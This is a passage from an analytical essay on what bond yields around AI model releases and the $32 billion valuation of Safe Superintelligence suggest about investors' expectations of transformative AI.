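Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first made this argument. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI for decades or the market was badly wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not appeared in interest rates.

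Economist Caleb Maresca offers another explanation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, AI that automates most work raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. AI moves wealth to people who own risky assets, while people who rely on wages may expect to consume less and so want to save.

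In this model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent, so a low interest rate doesn't make shares more valuable. At a discount rate of 20 percent, a dollar due in ten years is worth 16 cents. Chen's model suggests a lower discount rate for AI shares in particular, so theory doesn't even settle whether superintelligence should raise or lower the discount rate.

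### Bond yields around model releases

Bond prices offer some evidence of what investors believe. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how yields on US government bonds changed from 15 trading days before major AI releases to 15 trading days after. If investors saw the releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger, yields should have risen, but they fell.

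In July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi published a revised version with twice as many release dates.

| | September 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 15, in 2023 and 2024 | 30 dates, November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek | The same without DeepSeek |
| Fall in yields | Median above 0.1 percentage points for most bonds | Average above 0.1 points for some bonds |
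| Implied fall in the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance, per release | 0.208 points | 0.098 points |
| Or implied fall in expected yearly growth, per release | 0.104 points | 0.049 points |

The last two rows are alternative explanations of the same fall in yields, calculated with a simple model in which everyone shares the economy's gains and losses. The growth figures assume a risk aversion of two. Extinction and unlimited abundance appear together because money would be useless after either, so both would affect bond prices in the same way.

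The newer version tests whether the fall could be chance by comparing the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After an adjustment for testing many bonds at once, a fall this large would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time over the shorter period and 13 percent over 30 trading days on each side of a release.

Andrews and Farboodi also used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to judge whether each release was good news about AI progress. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around those 17, where the chance of a coincidence was 0.7 percent over the shorter period and 4 percent over the longer one. But another test, which shifts the yield data forwards and backwards in time, put these chances at 3 and 12 percent. Dropping two or three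 of the dates can also remove statistical significance.

Multiplying the simple model's estimate by 30 releases implies that expected growth fell by about 1.5 points a year. It would be strange if faster AI progress had led investors to expect slower economic growth. Maresca's explanation could reconcile falling yields with faster growth. So could the economist Ricardo Caballero's argument that AI's gains go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of them, which pushes interest rates down.

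*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that faster growth makes the US government more likely to repay its debts, so investors accept a lower yield. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear matching change in the price of insurance against a US default.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of closed models and rise around releases of open-weight ones. One possible explanation is that investors expect open-weight models to spread AI's gains more widely.

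The bond studies are moderately good evidence that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy, but very weak evidence for the winner-takes-all claim, since AI could transform the economy without making any one developer rich. Neither the American stock market nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around the releases. The direct effect on a valuation is also small, because lowering the discount rate by 0.1 percentage points raises the present value of a dollar due in 30 years by only about 3 percent.

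### Safe Superintelligence

Some companies have no ordinary business to value. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The company planned to build safe superintelligence without releasing products along the way (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*).

Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $5 billion in September 2024. By February 2025 it was raising money at over $30 billion, still with no revenue, according to Fortune (2025). A Financial Times report carried by OODA Loop put the final valuation at $32 billion. That is about $970 million for each of the 33 staff later found on LinkedIn, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), though LinkedIn may not list everyone.

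The company currently sells no tokens, so sales can't explain its $32 billion price. If the only possible outcomes are a $50 trillion win and nothing, that price implies a 0.064 percent chance of winning, or about one in 1,600. But the company will probably have to sell many more shares to pay for computing. If today's shareholders end up with a fifth of the company, the chance of winning must be about 0.32 percent to justify the same price.

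So even a tiny chance of superintelligence could justify the valuation, but investors may have had other reasons to buy.

The Financial Times attributed the funding to investors' appetite for start-ups led by prominent researchers. Sutskever helped create OpenAI's GPT models and AlexNet, an image-recognition system that began the current era of AI. The Decoder saw a similar trend at Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. But talent can't be the whole explanation, because a talented team is worth $32 billion only if it eventually builds something valuable or another company buys it.

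A larger developer might buy the company for its staff and research, which would limit investors' losses, especially if they have first claim on the money from the sale. Suppose an investor paid $500 million for 1.6 percent of the company, at a $32 billion valuation, and a buyer later paid $10 billion for all of it. The investor would get about $156 million with ordinary shares, but could recover the full $500 million with a right to be repaid first. Investors with that protection can agree to a $32 billion valuation without believing the company is worth that much.

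**Chip sales.** Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. The week of that report, Google's cloud division announced a deal to supply SSI with chips. In July 2026 Nvidia invested again, reportedly $5 billion. SSI said this investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

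If the company spent $4 billion of that on Nvidia's products at a 75 percent gross margin, Nvidia would get $3 billion back as gross profit, and its stake would cost it only $2 billion. Nvidia also gained a customer that had relied mainly on Google's chips. However, 智东西 reports that Nvidia agreed to the deal after getting close access to the company's secret research, so its investment may also show confidence in that research. Chip sales can't explain why Greenoaks, an investment firm, put in $500 million.

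**Speculation.** Investors could also buy because they expect to resell at a higher price. The valuation rose more than sixfold within months although the company had no product, and even investors had seen little of its research, according to The Decoder. The company's secret results might have improved enough to justify the increase, but demand for AI shares was so strong that the price could have risen without that progress.

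Greenoaks's investment in Safe Superintelligence is the hardest to explain without hope of enormous success. But a company that earned $5 billion a year could justify a $32 billion valuation if it got there soon enough, so the success would not have to be winner-takes-all. Safe Superintelligence might even become an ordinary business. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company, which had raised $7 billion, could be about to unveil its first product.
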